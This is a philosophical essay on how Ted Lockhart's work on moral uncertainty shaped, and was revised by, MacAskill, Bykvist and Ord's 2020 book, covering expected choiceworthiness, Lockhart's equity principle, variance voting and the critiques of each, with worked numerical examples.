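# Ted Lockhart's influence on MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's "Moral Uncertainty"

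## Lockhart's account of moral uncertainty and the credit the 2020 book gives him

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. Philosophers have written a great deal about which moral theory is true but, until recently, rather little about how to act when unsure which one is. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) was the first book-length treatment of the problem in modern times, and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) was the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take up Lockhart's question and the broad form of his answer, which is to weigh rival theories by how probable they are and how much is at stake according to each. However, they reject his way of putting the theories on one scale.

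MacAskill and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows all this, she may not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she can't find that out by learning more about bed nets.

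Alice has credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim or theory, from 0 to 1. She might have a credence of 0.2 in the view that strangers have a strong claim on her money, and 0.8 in the view that they don't. MacAskill and colleagues call such views moral theories. They use the term loosely, to cover both a complete system such as utilitarianism and a position on a single point, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. They need a theory to rank the options by choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons, according to that theory, for choosing an option. Some theories also supply rough amounts, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third.

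Lockhart and MacAskill and colleagues all ask what someone in Alice's position should do, given her credences. Lockhart asks what it is reasonable to do when one cannot be sure what one morally ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues ask which option is "appropriate", meaning the option that a rational and morally conscientious person with these credences would prefer. An appropriate option need not be the right one. If strangers have no claim on Alice's £20, spending it on the meal was permissible, but giving it away may still have been the sensible choice for someone who couldn't rule out that they do.

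MacAskill and colleagues think this predicament is ordinary, because ethics is hard, equally reflective people disagree about it, and people overrate their own certainty. In psychological research they cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run that test directly on fundamental moral beliefs, but MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to expect people to be less overconfident about them.

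### From the most probable option to expected rightness

Lockhart first wrote about moral uncertainty in *Another Moral Standard*, a five-page article published in *Mind* in 1977. His book on the subject followed in 2000. In it he argues that moral philosophy has failed to address how people should make decisions when they are morally uncertain, and he adapts decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, to fill the gap.

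Lockhart's main principle, as Brian Weatherson puts it in his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, is that you should perform the action you are most confident is morally permissible. On this principle, someone who is fairly sure that eating sirloin is permissible, and certain that eating tofu is, should eat the tofu. Someone who is certain that large donations to famine relief are permissible, but not certain that keeping the money is, should donate. The principle is not tied to one political side. Lockhart also applies it to abortion, where it implies that a woman with any doubt that the procedure is permissible should decline it, at least in the usual case where she has almost no doubt that declining is permissible.

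Most of the book consists of case studies (abortion, patient confidentiality, *Roe v. Wade* and, briefly, charitable giving), and Lockhart amends the principle as he goes. Weatherson counts three main amendments:

- If moral rightness comes in degrees, one should maximize the expected degree of moral rightness, which is the average of an action's rightness over the theories, weighted by credence.
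- If one cannot work out which action does that, one should choose the action that most probably does it or, more generally, the one with the highest expectation of expected rightness.
- One should apply the test to whole courses of action and not to single acts.

Lockhart hoped the case studies would be of practical use. People who will never agree on whether abortion is wrong might still agree on what to do while they are unsure, and an applied ethicist could then give good advice without first resolving their disagreement.

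The first amendment matters most for what came later, and Alice's choice about her £20 shows how it works. Suppose that on the demanding theory giving scores 10 and the meal 0. On the other theory, which takes account of what Alice owes herself and her friends, the meal scores 1 and giving 0. If her credence is 0.2 in the demanding theory and 0.8 in the other, the meal is more likely to be right, but giving has the higher expected score (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If her credence in the demanding theory falls to 0.05, the meal has the higher expected score, 0.95 to 0.5.

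The sum makes sense only if the 10 and the 1 are on a common scale. Lockhart got such a scale from an equity principle, which treats the best options under each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Under that principle, the two values could not have been compared as 10 to 1. It is the main part of his account that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject.

Commentators differ on whether Lockhart rejected or only refined the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Weatherson presents expected rightness as an amendment to a principle that Lockhart endorses. Andrew Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, takes it to be the conclusion of the main line of argument. MacAskill and colleagues, who call the original rule My Favorite Option, write that Lockhart suggests it on page 26 and "ultimately rejects it". The disagreement is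 smaller than it looks, because if every action is either right (1) or wrong (0), its expected rightness is the probability that it is right, and the two rules give the same advice. They give different advice only when rightness has degrees, and in that case Lockhart favors expected rightness, so it is fair to call that his considered view.

Weatherson doubted that the principle had any authority. In his example, Jane is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a fellow subway passenger convinces her that morality demands impersonal concern for everyone, and that she ought to visit whichever patient most needs a visitor. She visits her friend anyway, because she wants to, and feels a little guilty. If the passenger was wrong, Jane did the right thing, out of care for her friend, and got what she most wanted. Weatherson can find nothing to criticize in what she did, even though she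 broke Lockhart's principle by doing what she thought was probably wrong.

Lockhart compares people who do right against their better judgement to gamblers who stake their life savings on a long shot and happen to win. Weatherson thinks the comparison fails because a gambler wants to back the winner, whichever it turns out to be, whereas a good person wants to visit a friend for the friend's sake. The philosopher Michael Smith called a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, a moral fetish.

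MacAskill and colleagues argue against this "fetishism objection" in their first chapter. Their definition of an appropriate option already answers part of it, because it concerns what a *morally conscientious* person would prefer, and Weatherson had allowed that someone with the general desire to do right might be required to follow Lockhart's principle. The definition does not answer the harder part of the objection, which is Weatherson's view that nobody needs to have that desire and that people who often acted from it would be morally worse for it.

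Sepielli's objections were more technical. He found the book convincing on the whole, but objected to the equity principle and asked how Lockhart's framework could represent theories that give some considerations absolute priority over others, and theories that recognize supererogation (acts that are good beyond what duty requires).

### From thesis to book

MacAskill wrote both his 2010 BPhil thesis and his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), on moral uncertainty at Oxford. Bykvist and John Broome supervised the doctoral thesis. Ord's role was less formal and possibly larger. MacAskill recalls that their first meeting, in a graveyard at St Edmund Hall, lasted five hours, and writes that without it he would not have had the confidence to pursue the topic.

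According to the acknowledgements in the 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues based chapters 2 to 6, chapters 8 and 9 and the first two sections of chapter 1 partly on the doctoral thesis, many passages of which cited unpublished work by Ord. Several chapters first appeared as articles. Chapter 2, which defends maximizing expected choiceworthiness, comes largely from a 2019 paper by MacAskill and Ord. Chapter 3, on theories that only rank options, comes from a paper that MacAskill published in *Mind* in 2016, and chapter 4, on theories that cannot be compared, comes from one by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. Part of chapter 6 comes from a 2013 article. The last section of chapter 1 draws on two papers by Bykvist, and chapter 7, on whether people who deny that moral judgements are beliefs can make sense of moral uncertainty, draws on two he wrote with Jonas Olson. Chapter 8 shares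 its title with *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, an article in which MacAskill (2019) argues that philosophers have so far drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

Lockhart does not appear in the acknowledgements of the thesis or the book, although the book's acknowledgements include Sepielli, Jacob Ross and Johan Gustafsson, who all wrote on the same problem. These lists mostly name people who commented on drafts, so his absence is little evidence of how much the book owes to his ideas. It does suggest that whatever he contributed came through his published work.

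### Where the authors name Lockhart

At the start of the thesis, MacAskill calls the question of how to act under such uncertainty "largely neglected". Lockhart had made much the same complaint in 2000. MacAskill writes that "recently, some philosophers" have proposed norms for it, and his footnote gives Guerrero, Lockhart, Oddie, Ross and Sepielli as examples, in alphabetical order. He doesn't indicate there that Lockhart had written a whole book on the subject, years before three of the others published the works cited.

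The 2020 introduction is more generous to Lockhart, but oddly, the passages that credit his book don't name it. MacAskill and colleagues write on page 2 that in modern times "only one book and fewer than twenty published articles" treat the topic at length, and on page 8 they call their own "only the second modern book" on it. A footnote on page 2 explains that they say "modern" because Catholic theologians, from Bartolomé de Medina in 1577 to Alphonsus Liguori in 1755, had discussed similar issues extensively. Readers have to identify Lockhart's book from later notes.

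MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge Lockhart's priority most plainly in another footnote, on page 61. They write that the first modern article on moral uncertainty "appears to be" Lockhart's of 1977, followed by James Greenwell's on abortion in December of that year and Raymond Pfeiffer's in 1985. They thank the philosopher Christian Tarsney for bringing these articles to their attention. If they learned of the 1977 article from Tarsney, it probably did little to shape their theory, and any influence Lockhart had on them probably came through his book.

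Chapter 2 defends a rule of the same form as Lockhart's but does not credit him with it. MacAskill and colleagues open the chapter by remarking that maximizing expected choiceworthiness "has often been suggested in the literature", without naming anyone. They cite Lockhart twice in the chapter, once for My Favorite Option, fairly noting that he gave it up, and once for raising the objection that a maximizing rule leaves no room for supererogation. A reader would not learn from either citation that he had defended expected rightness twenty years earlier. A footnote at the start of chapter 3 also cites him, with Ross and Sepielli, as a source for the phrase "problem of intertheoretic comparisons", which refers to the problem of comparing how much is at stake on one theory with how much is at stake on another.

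In Chapter 2, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also leave an overlap with Lockhart unacknowledged. They discuss the objection that their rule demands too much, because almost everyone has some credence in Peter Singer's argument that the affluent must give away a large part of their income. They reply that a person may also have credence in a view on which spending the money on herself, her family or her friends is the better choice, so the answer depends on how probable she finds Singer's view. Lockhart made a similar reply on page 109 of his book. According to Weatherson's review, Lockhart's principle does not recommend large donations to people who think it probable enough that such giving is very bad, given their obligations to themselves and those nearest to them. MacAskill and colleagues had seen this report, since they quote a sentence from the same paragraph of the review. The reply is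 a natural one, and they develop it further than Lockhart seems to have done, with rough thresholds for how much credence in Singer's view would make the rule favour giving, but a reference to him would have been appropriate.

None of this amounts to concealment, and the same people are more explicit elsewhere. In the article behind chapter 4, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list Lockhart first among those who defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) treat Lockhart's book as the turning point. They write that the question had begun to re-emerge toward the end of the twentieth century and has received "much more sustained and general attention" since 2000. They also list Lockhart first among defenders of the expectational view, but the list is in date order,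 so his position in it doesn't indicate his importance.

Tarsney and colleagues also credit Lockhart with the name "My Favorite Theory" for the rule of following the theory one finds most probable. In the 2020 book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord had introduced the label simply as what "we call" the view, and had quoted Edward Gracely, writing in 1996, as its advocate. The encyclopedia entry cites Greenwell's 1977 article among the early work but, unlike the book, leaves out Lockhart's article of the same year, which Tarsney had pointed out.

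## Expected choiceworthiness: what the book keeps and what it argues anew

The rule that Lockhart and MacAskill and colleagues share fits on one line. If C(T) is a person's credence in theory T, and CW(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = C(T1) × CW1(A) + C(T2) × CW2(A) + … + C(Tn) × CWn(A),

and the appropriate option is the one with the highest total. Lockhart's expected degree of moral rightness is the same sum, with the degree of rightness of A on each theory in place of the CW terms.

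When options are compared by strength of reasons instead of rightness, non-moral reasons count too. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Harry thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but he isn't sure. If only rightness counts, the vegetarian meal is at least as good as the meat on either view, because it is permissible whether or not animals matter. But Harry would enjoy the meat more, so if animals don't matter, he has a reason to eat it and no reason not to. He therefore has to weigh that reason against the chance that animals do matter. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that dominance arguments, in which one option is at least as good as its rival on every theory and better on some, will almost never settle such cases.

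The change also produces some odd labels. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call an option permissible only if no other option is more choiceworthy. They therefore have to call giving money away "slightly wrong" when a person has a selfish reason to keep it and no reason to give it away, and they do so in one of their tables.

Only the differences in choiceworthiness between options affect how the sum ranks them, so the scale needs no zero point or maximum. Adding 50 to every option's choiceworthiness on one theory, for example, raises every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the numbers can reflect who is acting as well as how good the results are, so a theory that forbids a person to kill even to prevent other killings isn't excluded from the start.

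### Why the stakes matter

My Favorite Option already improves on My Favorite Theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended versions of My Favorite Theory, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival that forbids what utilitarianism requires. Under My Favorite Theory, she follows utilitarianism because it is more probable. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30% credence, she has to switch to the rival, although nothing relevant to her choice has changed.

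Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. The 98 versions agree about her present choice but differ in rare cases, so she has to follow utilitarianism, which she is 98% sure is false. My Favorite Option avoids both results because it depends only on which option is most likely to be permissible.

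My Favorite Option still ignores how much is at stake. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a person has 51% credence in T1 and 49% in T2. On T1, option A is permissible and B is slightly wrong. On T2, A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. My Favorite Option picks A. They give no figures, but suppose that a permissible option scores 0, the slight wrong −1 and the grave wrong −100. Then A has an expected score of 0.49 × −100 = −49, and B has 0.51 × −1 = −0.51. A would have the higher expected score only if the grave wrong were less than about 1.04 times as bad as the slight one or, with the ratio kept at 100 to 1, if the credence in T2 were below about 1%.

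To make the case vivid, they imagine someone who leans slightly towards the view that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent harm, and who could seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. They think it would be reckless to go ahead. (The labels in their text don't fit their table, where doing the harm has to be option A.)

Lockhart's rule agrees with theirs here only if the grave wrong can count for more than the slight one, and his equity principle doesn't allow that when there are just two options. A is the best option on T1 and the worst on T2, and B is the reverse, so the choice depends only on the credences, which favour A. Lockhart gave up My Favorite Option in principle, but in a choice like this his own scale gives the same result.

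The two accounts can agree when there is a third option. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's. The table shows the totals of the welfare figures that MacAskill and colleagues give.

| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare has full value (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
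|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is certain to be slightly wrong, so My Favorite Option rules it out, yet it has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness. It also scores highest on Lockhart's scale, where the best option in each column gets 1 and the worst 0. Splitting scores 0.97 and each of the others 0.5. The Happier Lives Institute describes a similar case with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, in which one of the two dangerous options is the only appropriate choice under My Favorite Option.

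### The argument for averaging

MacAskill and colleagues write that maximizing expected choiceworthiness "has so far received little in the way of positive argument". MacAskill and Ord had already written almost the same sentence in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), the article the chapter is based on.

Lockhart had offered an argument of a kind when he presented his principle as a norm of rational action. If rightness comes in degrees, someone who wants to do right should presumably care about how much rightness is at stake as well as the odds, just as a gambler cares about the size of the prize. But this assumes that decision theory applies to moral doubt, which a sceptic denies. The remark is therefore roughly fair to Lockhart. It is less fair to Sepielli, whom MacAskill and colleagues cite nine pages later for "an argument of this sort" when they set out their own.

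The book argues that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. People can be unsure about necessary and contingent truths, and about biology and history, but nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of rational choice, so making an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is true, even if all moral truths are necessary. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. Whether it is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but a person who hasn't worked the digit out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues admit that standard probability theory can't represent such a person, since it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, but everyone who bets on mathematics has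 that problem, whatever they think about ethics.

In MacAskill and colleagues' other example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual (what can chickens experience?) or moral (what makes something a person?). If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, whether she should eat chicken could depend on which kind she had, and it might be worth spending a good deal to find out first, a conclusion they find bizarre.

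The chicken example is the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't rely on an analogy with money. Neither example shows that averaging is the correct way to treat any kind of uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and they would apply Lara Buchak's rule to moral theories too if she is right that rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes when they take risks.

They also restrict the rule in a way that a bet on π would not suggest, since dollars measure both of its outcomes. Moral theories may have no common unit. The rule applies as it stands only where two conditions hold:

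- Every theory in which the person has credence is an interval-scale theory. If a theory ranks murder below lying and lying below telling the truth, but gives no sense to how far apart they are, there is nothing to average.
- Differences on one theory can be compared in size with differences on another. It is hard to know even where to begin if one asks whether killing one person to save fifty matters more on a theory of rights or on utilitarianism.

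Where Lockhart relied on his equity principle, MacAskill and colleagues treat the cases that fail these conditions separately, with other methods.

### What Weatherson's review changed

In his review of Lockhart, Weatherson asked what kind of "should" the principle contained, since it seemed to be neither a moral norm nor a norm of rationality. MacAskill and colleagues cite the review for this worry and spend most of their first chapter on it and related objections.

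MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord start with the case of Susan. Splitting the drug is wrong on both of the views she takes seriously, so in one sense she certainly ought not to do it. But it also seems to be what she ought to do, and reaching that conclusion gives her no reason to change her mind about either view. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both views. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the second sense may be a moral "ought" at a higher level, or that it may describe what is rational for someone who cares about doing right and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones.

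Weatherson would call such a person a fetishist. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that one can care about a friend and also about whether one is acting rightly, and that a person who cared only about the friend would be missing something. If she comes to believe that an action is wrong, that belief ought to affect what she cares about. They also draw on Weatherson's concession, in a later article, that a person may reasonably avoid an action because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. Similarly, someone who is sure that compassion is a virtue but can't decide whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has reason to choose the compassionate act over the macho one, and she can see this without an abstract desire to do right.

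The remaining case is Jane, who visited her friend in hospital while believing that she probably ought to visit a stranger. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same kind of case using Huckleberry Finn, who frees a slave out of compassion although he seems convinced that it is wrong. They judge separately whether a person cares about what actually matters and whether her preferences fit her own moral beliefs. On their account, Jane does well on the first but falls short on the second, because a fully conscientious person with her beliefs would not have done what she did. This verdict is milder than Lockhart's comparison with a gambler. Weatherson could accept most of it and still deny that Jane should have visited the stranger instead.

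### Demanding conclusions

Weatherson also worried that the principle's consequences were striking enough to refute it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rejecting their rule as too demanding counts the same consideration twice. The demandingness of Singer's view is a reason to give it a lower credence, and once a person has lowered her credence, she can't also use that demandingness as an objection to a rule that already takes her credence into account.

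They also put rough numbers on the choice, using a figure of about $3,200 to save the life of a child in extreme poverty. By common-sense morality, it would be wrong for someone in a rich country to refuse to spend that much to rescue a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues think this holds even if the money removed only a one-in-ten chance of drowning. Failing to give if Singer is right is therefore at least ten times as serious as giving needlessly if he is wrong, and anyone with a credence of 10% or more in his view should give. The intuition is less certain when the chance is one in a hundred, so a person whose credence is below 1% may keep her money.

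This shows that not every doubt is enough to support the conclusion, but the rule may still be demanding. Ten per cent is a low credence to have in an argument that many people find hard to answer, and for anyone whose credence is at least that high, the only defence left is the reply about double counting.

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, propose a different remedy. They agree that probability alone can't decide, so a woman who is 51% confident that abortion is permissible, but thinks that it would otherwise be akin to murder, should not regard it as permitted. But they think that earlier writers conflated what it is best to do when uncertain with what one is permitted to do. Their example is Sue, who could pay for an excellent private school for her son, or send him to an adequate state school and give the fees to charity. Many moral theories would permit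 either choice. Barry and Tomlin therefore want her to evaluate sets of options (both schools, say, or the state school alone) and ask which set she may choose from.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this account is unclear in places and requires one to make sense of the idea that it is morally bad for morality to be demanding. Barry and Tomlin concede that comparing theories becomes harder when one compares sets. Their question is still a good one, but MacAskill and colleagues mostly do not address it, since they rank options by appropriateness and do not offer a theory of what an uncertain person is permitted to do.

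### Supererogation

The same gap appears with acts that go beyond duty. Suppose that, on some theory, running into a burning house to save a stranger is heroic and staying outside is permissible. This is awkward to express in degrees of rightness. If both acts are fully right, they get the same number, and the sum doesn't reflect the heroism. If the rescue gets a higher number, staying outside is less than fully right, and the rescue no longer goes beyond duty.

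According to Barry and Tomlin, Lockhart argues in his fifth chapter against supererogatory acts and treats the right and the morally best together. They allow that his arguments may be good, but think the conclusion is too controversial to build into a theory of moral uncertainty. They seem right, since people are morally uncertain about whether supererogation exists, and someone who thinks it probably does needs advice too.

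MacAskill and colleagues try to accommodate supererogation, and distinguish three accounts of it. On the first, a supererogatory act is one that deserves praise. On the second, it is tied for most choiceworthy and does better than its rivals on reasons that concern other people. Neither account causes trouble, because neither affects the choiceworthiness figures. On the third, an act is merely supererogatory when the reasons for it are stronger than those for the alternatives, but not by enough to make it a duty. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this account, and advise anyone who holds it to assign the supererogatory act higher choiceworthiness than the alternative while still counting both as permissible. This requires them to suspend their own definition of a permissible option as one that is maximally choiceworthy. They admit that a difficulty remains, because someone *certain* of such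 a theory would know that both acts were morally permissible, yet the rule would still single out one of them as appropriate.

### Abortion and dinner

Lockhart concludes that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases. He adds that, if his argument is sound, much of what philosophers have written about abortion is unnecessary for practical purposes. MacAskill and colleagues restate the argument with Isobel, who is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks it unlikely that her fetus has a right to life. If she has an abortion and is mistaken, she does something gravely wrong. If she carries the pregnancy to term and gives the child up for adoption, she makes a large personal sacrifice but takes no comparable moral risk. Her position is like that of a driver who could speed round a blind corner when there is probably nobody in the road.

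MacAskill and colleagues think that Lockhart and others have applied such arguments too simply, first because there are moral risks on both sides. Isobel should have some credence in views on which it is wrong to bring another person into an overpopulated world, or to create a life that isn't happy enough. On other views, creating a happy person is good, which would strengthen the case against abortion. Pregnancy also takes time and money that could be used to save lives elsewhere, and a person who accepts both that abortion is permissible and Singer's view of giving might think herself obliged to end the pregnancy.

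Eating meat has similar complications. Buying beef or lamb leads farmers to raise more animals, some of which may have lives worth living, and on some views that counts in favour of buying the meat. A strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up $3,200 over forty years, which could instead save a child.

Their second complaint is about comparing theories. Suppose that on ordinary morality an animal's welfare has a ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's. A person could come to think the two have equal weight by raising the value of animals or by lowering the value of humans. MacAskill and colleagues give figures for Harry's dinner in each case. On ordinary morality, chicken scores 99 and the vegetarian meal 10. If the value of animals rises, the scores become −9,900 and 10, and Harry should avoid the chicken once his credence in equality passes about 0.9%. If the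 value of humans falls, the scores become −0.99 and 0.001, and his credence has to reach about 99% before he should avoid it.

That contrast damages the older arguments less than it seems to. Harry can have some credence in both versions, and then the one with the higher stakes will usually determine what he should do. MacAskill and colleagues accept this "to some extent", though they worry about letting a very small credence determine the decision.

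Even so, Lockhart's conclusion about abortion doesn't follow. If Isobel doubts that killing is worse than letting die, the high-stakes version of her doubt is that letting someone die is as bad as ordinary morality takes killing to be. Her largest moral consideration may then be the people she could save with the money a child would cost her, at least if she would really give it away. Lockhart himself allowed for this kind of complication when he wrote about charity. MacAskill and colleagues claim that nobody can reach his conclusion about abortion without first arguing about how probable the rival views are, which Lockhart hoped to make unnecessary. They don't claim that the conclusion is false.

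## Giving moral theories equal say: Lockhart's equity principle against variance voting

Averaging needs a common unit, and an interval-scale theory doesn't provide one. Such a theory specifies how large one difference between options is relative to another. Multiplying all its scores by ten preserves those proportions, so the new scores represent the theory equally well, but they have ten times the effect on the average.

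MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has 50% credence in each of two theories:

| Option | T1 | T2 | Average of the raw scores | Average on Lockhart's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

C wins narrowly on the raw scores, but only because T2's scores happen to run from 0 to 100. If they ran from 0 to 10, B would win easily.

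Agreement between two theories about a case doesn't necessarily give them a common unit of value. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, for instance, agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues test whether this gives the theories a common unit, using the example of Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a certain drug. Suppose that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, a ratio of 9 to 1. If both are 64, it is worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, a ratio of more than 16 to 1. The supposed common unit therefore changes with the patients' age. If even two theories this similar have no common unit, a person unsure between them needs another way to decide.

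### Fair competition among theories

Lockhart applies his equity principle (in full, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories) separately in each situation, so the best available action gets the same score on every theory, and so does the worst. He makes an exception for a theory that rates all the available actions the same, and counts them all as maximally right on that theory. This doesn't affect the ranking, since the theory adds the same amount to every action's total. In the table, Lockhart's scale turns T1's scores into 1, 0.9 and 0, and T2's into 0, 0.9 and 1. B, which is nearly the best option on both theories, wins.

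Lockhart expected critics to say that he had concocted the principle to save the idea of hedging between theories. He replied that it could be seen as a rule of fair competition, like the democratic rule that every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however strongly the voter feels. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. Under Lockhart's rule each theory always uses the whole range. (Ord has since worked on a different political model. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it.)

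Sepielli had complained in his review of Lockhart's book that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. He presented a longer critique at a conference in 2008 and published it five years later. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, argues that the principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, gives inconsistent comparisons between theories, and can lead a person into a course of action that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. A pair of choices with invented figures shows all of this:

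| Choice | Option | T1 (40%) | T2 (60%) | Score under the equity principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Monday | B | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Tuesday | C | 5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Tuesday | D | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Tuesday | E | 0 | −18 | 0 |

The principle recommends B on Monday and C on Tuesday. Without E, it would recommend D on Tuesday, but E scores so low on T2 that the difference between C and D is only a tenth of T2's range. A difference of 2 on T2 therefore counts for less on Tuesday than a difference of 1 did on Monday. If the scores add up over the two days, B and C total 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while A and D would have totaled 10 and 2, which is better on both theories.

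One could avoid this by fixing the scale once and for all, using the best and worst conceivable options instead of the best and worst available ones. Sepielli considers this version without endorsing it. Tarsney reports in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that it fails for most forms of consequentialism, which have no highest or lowest conceivable value.

Sepielli also argues that the principle is arbitrary. Even if theories deserve some kind of equal treatment, he asks why we should equalize their best and worst values rather than, say, their best and average values. The economist Amartya Sen had made the same point about people's preferences in 1970. He wrote that setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 looks fair, but so does setting the worst at 0 and the sum of the values of all the options at 1.

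### What MacAskill and colleagues keep

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary but keep the ideal behind it, which they call equal say. On this ideal, incomparable theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. They grant Sepielli that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If little is at stake on a theory, a person should represent it that way, even if other theories then outweigh it. But where no fact settles how the stakes on two theories compare, equal say can't misrepresent them, and any other choice of unit favours one theory.

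Their example is average and total utilitarianism. Suppose one matches the two theories so that they agree about a world with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous on total utilitarianism and tiny on average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism determines nearly every decision about population. If one matches them at a world of 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism determines nearly all of these decisions.

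*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the article by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord that this chapter draws on, adds a case about fanaticism. A person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If she assumes that a life has the same value in both views, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people, a result that giving the two views equal say would prevent.

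Their own proposal is variance voting. The variance of a theory is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The rule rescales each score as follows:

normalized score of A = (CW(A) − mean) / standard deviation

The appropriate option is then the one with the highest credence-weighted average of normalized scores. Subtracting the mean is optional, because it doesn't affect the ranking. If all the options are equal according to a theory, its standard deviation is zero, so its scores stay as they are.

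MacAskill and colleagues first support this rule with drawings of four kinds of theory. On a bipolar theory, options cluster at the top and the bottom, as when all violations of rights are about equally wrong and everything else is permissible. On an outlier theory most options are similar and a few are extremely good or bad. On a top-heavy theory most options are near the top and a few are terrible, and a bottom-heavy theory is the reverse. The drawings carry no figures, but ten options with invented scores from 0 to 1 give the idea:

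| Theory | Scores | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | five at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Outlier | one at 1, eight at 0.5, one at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Top-heavy | nine at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Bottom-heavy | one at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Each rule divides a theory's scores by the figure in that rule's column, so a smaller figure gives the theory more influence. Equalizing the distance from best to mean gives the top-heavy theory nine times the weight of its mirror image, which is hard to defend. Lockhart's rule avoids that, but it gives the bipolar theory the same range as the outlier theory, even though half of the bipolar theory's options are at each extreme. Variance voting treats the mirror images alike and gives the bipolar theory a smaller range than the outlier theory.

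### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill and colleagues call these cases suggestive and add two formal arguments, both based on proofs by Cotton-Barratt. One starts from a uniform theory, which gives every option the same score and so has no influence on any decision. One might therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. With two options, one can plot each theory as a point on a graph. A theory that scores them −4 and 1 has a mean of −1.5, so the nearest uniform point is (−1.5, −1.5), and the distance to it is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. MacAskill and colleagues say that this distance equals the standard deviation, which is 2.5, but it is actually the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the number of options is the same for every theory, so giving all theories the same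 distance still gives them the same variance.

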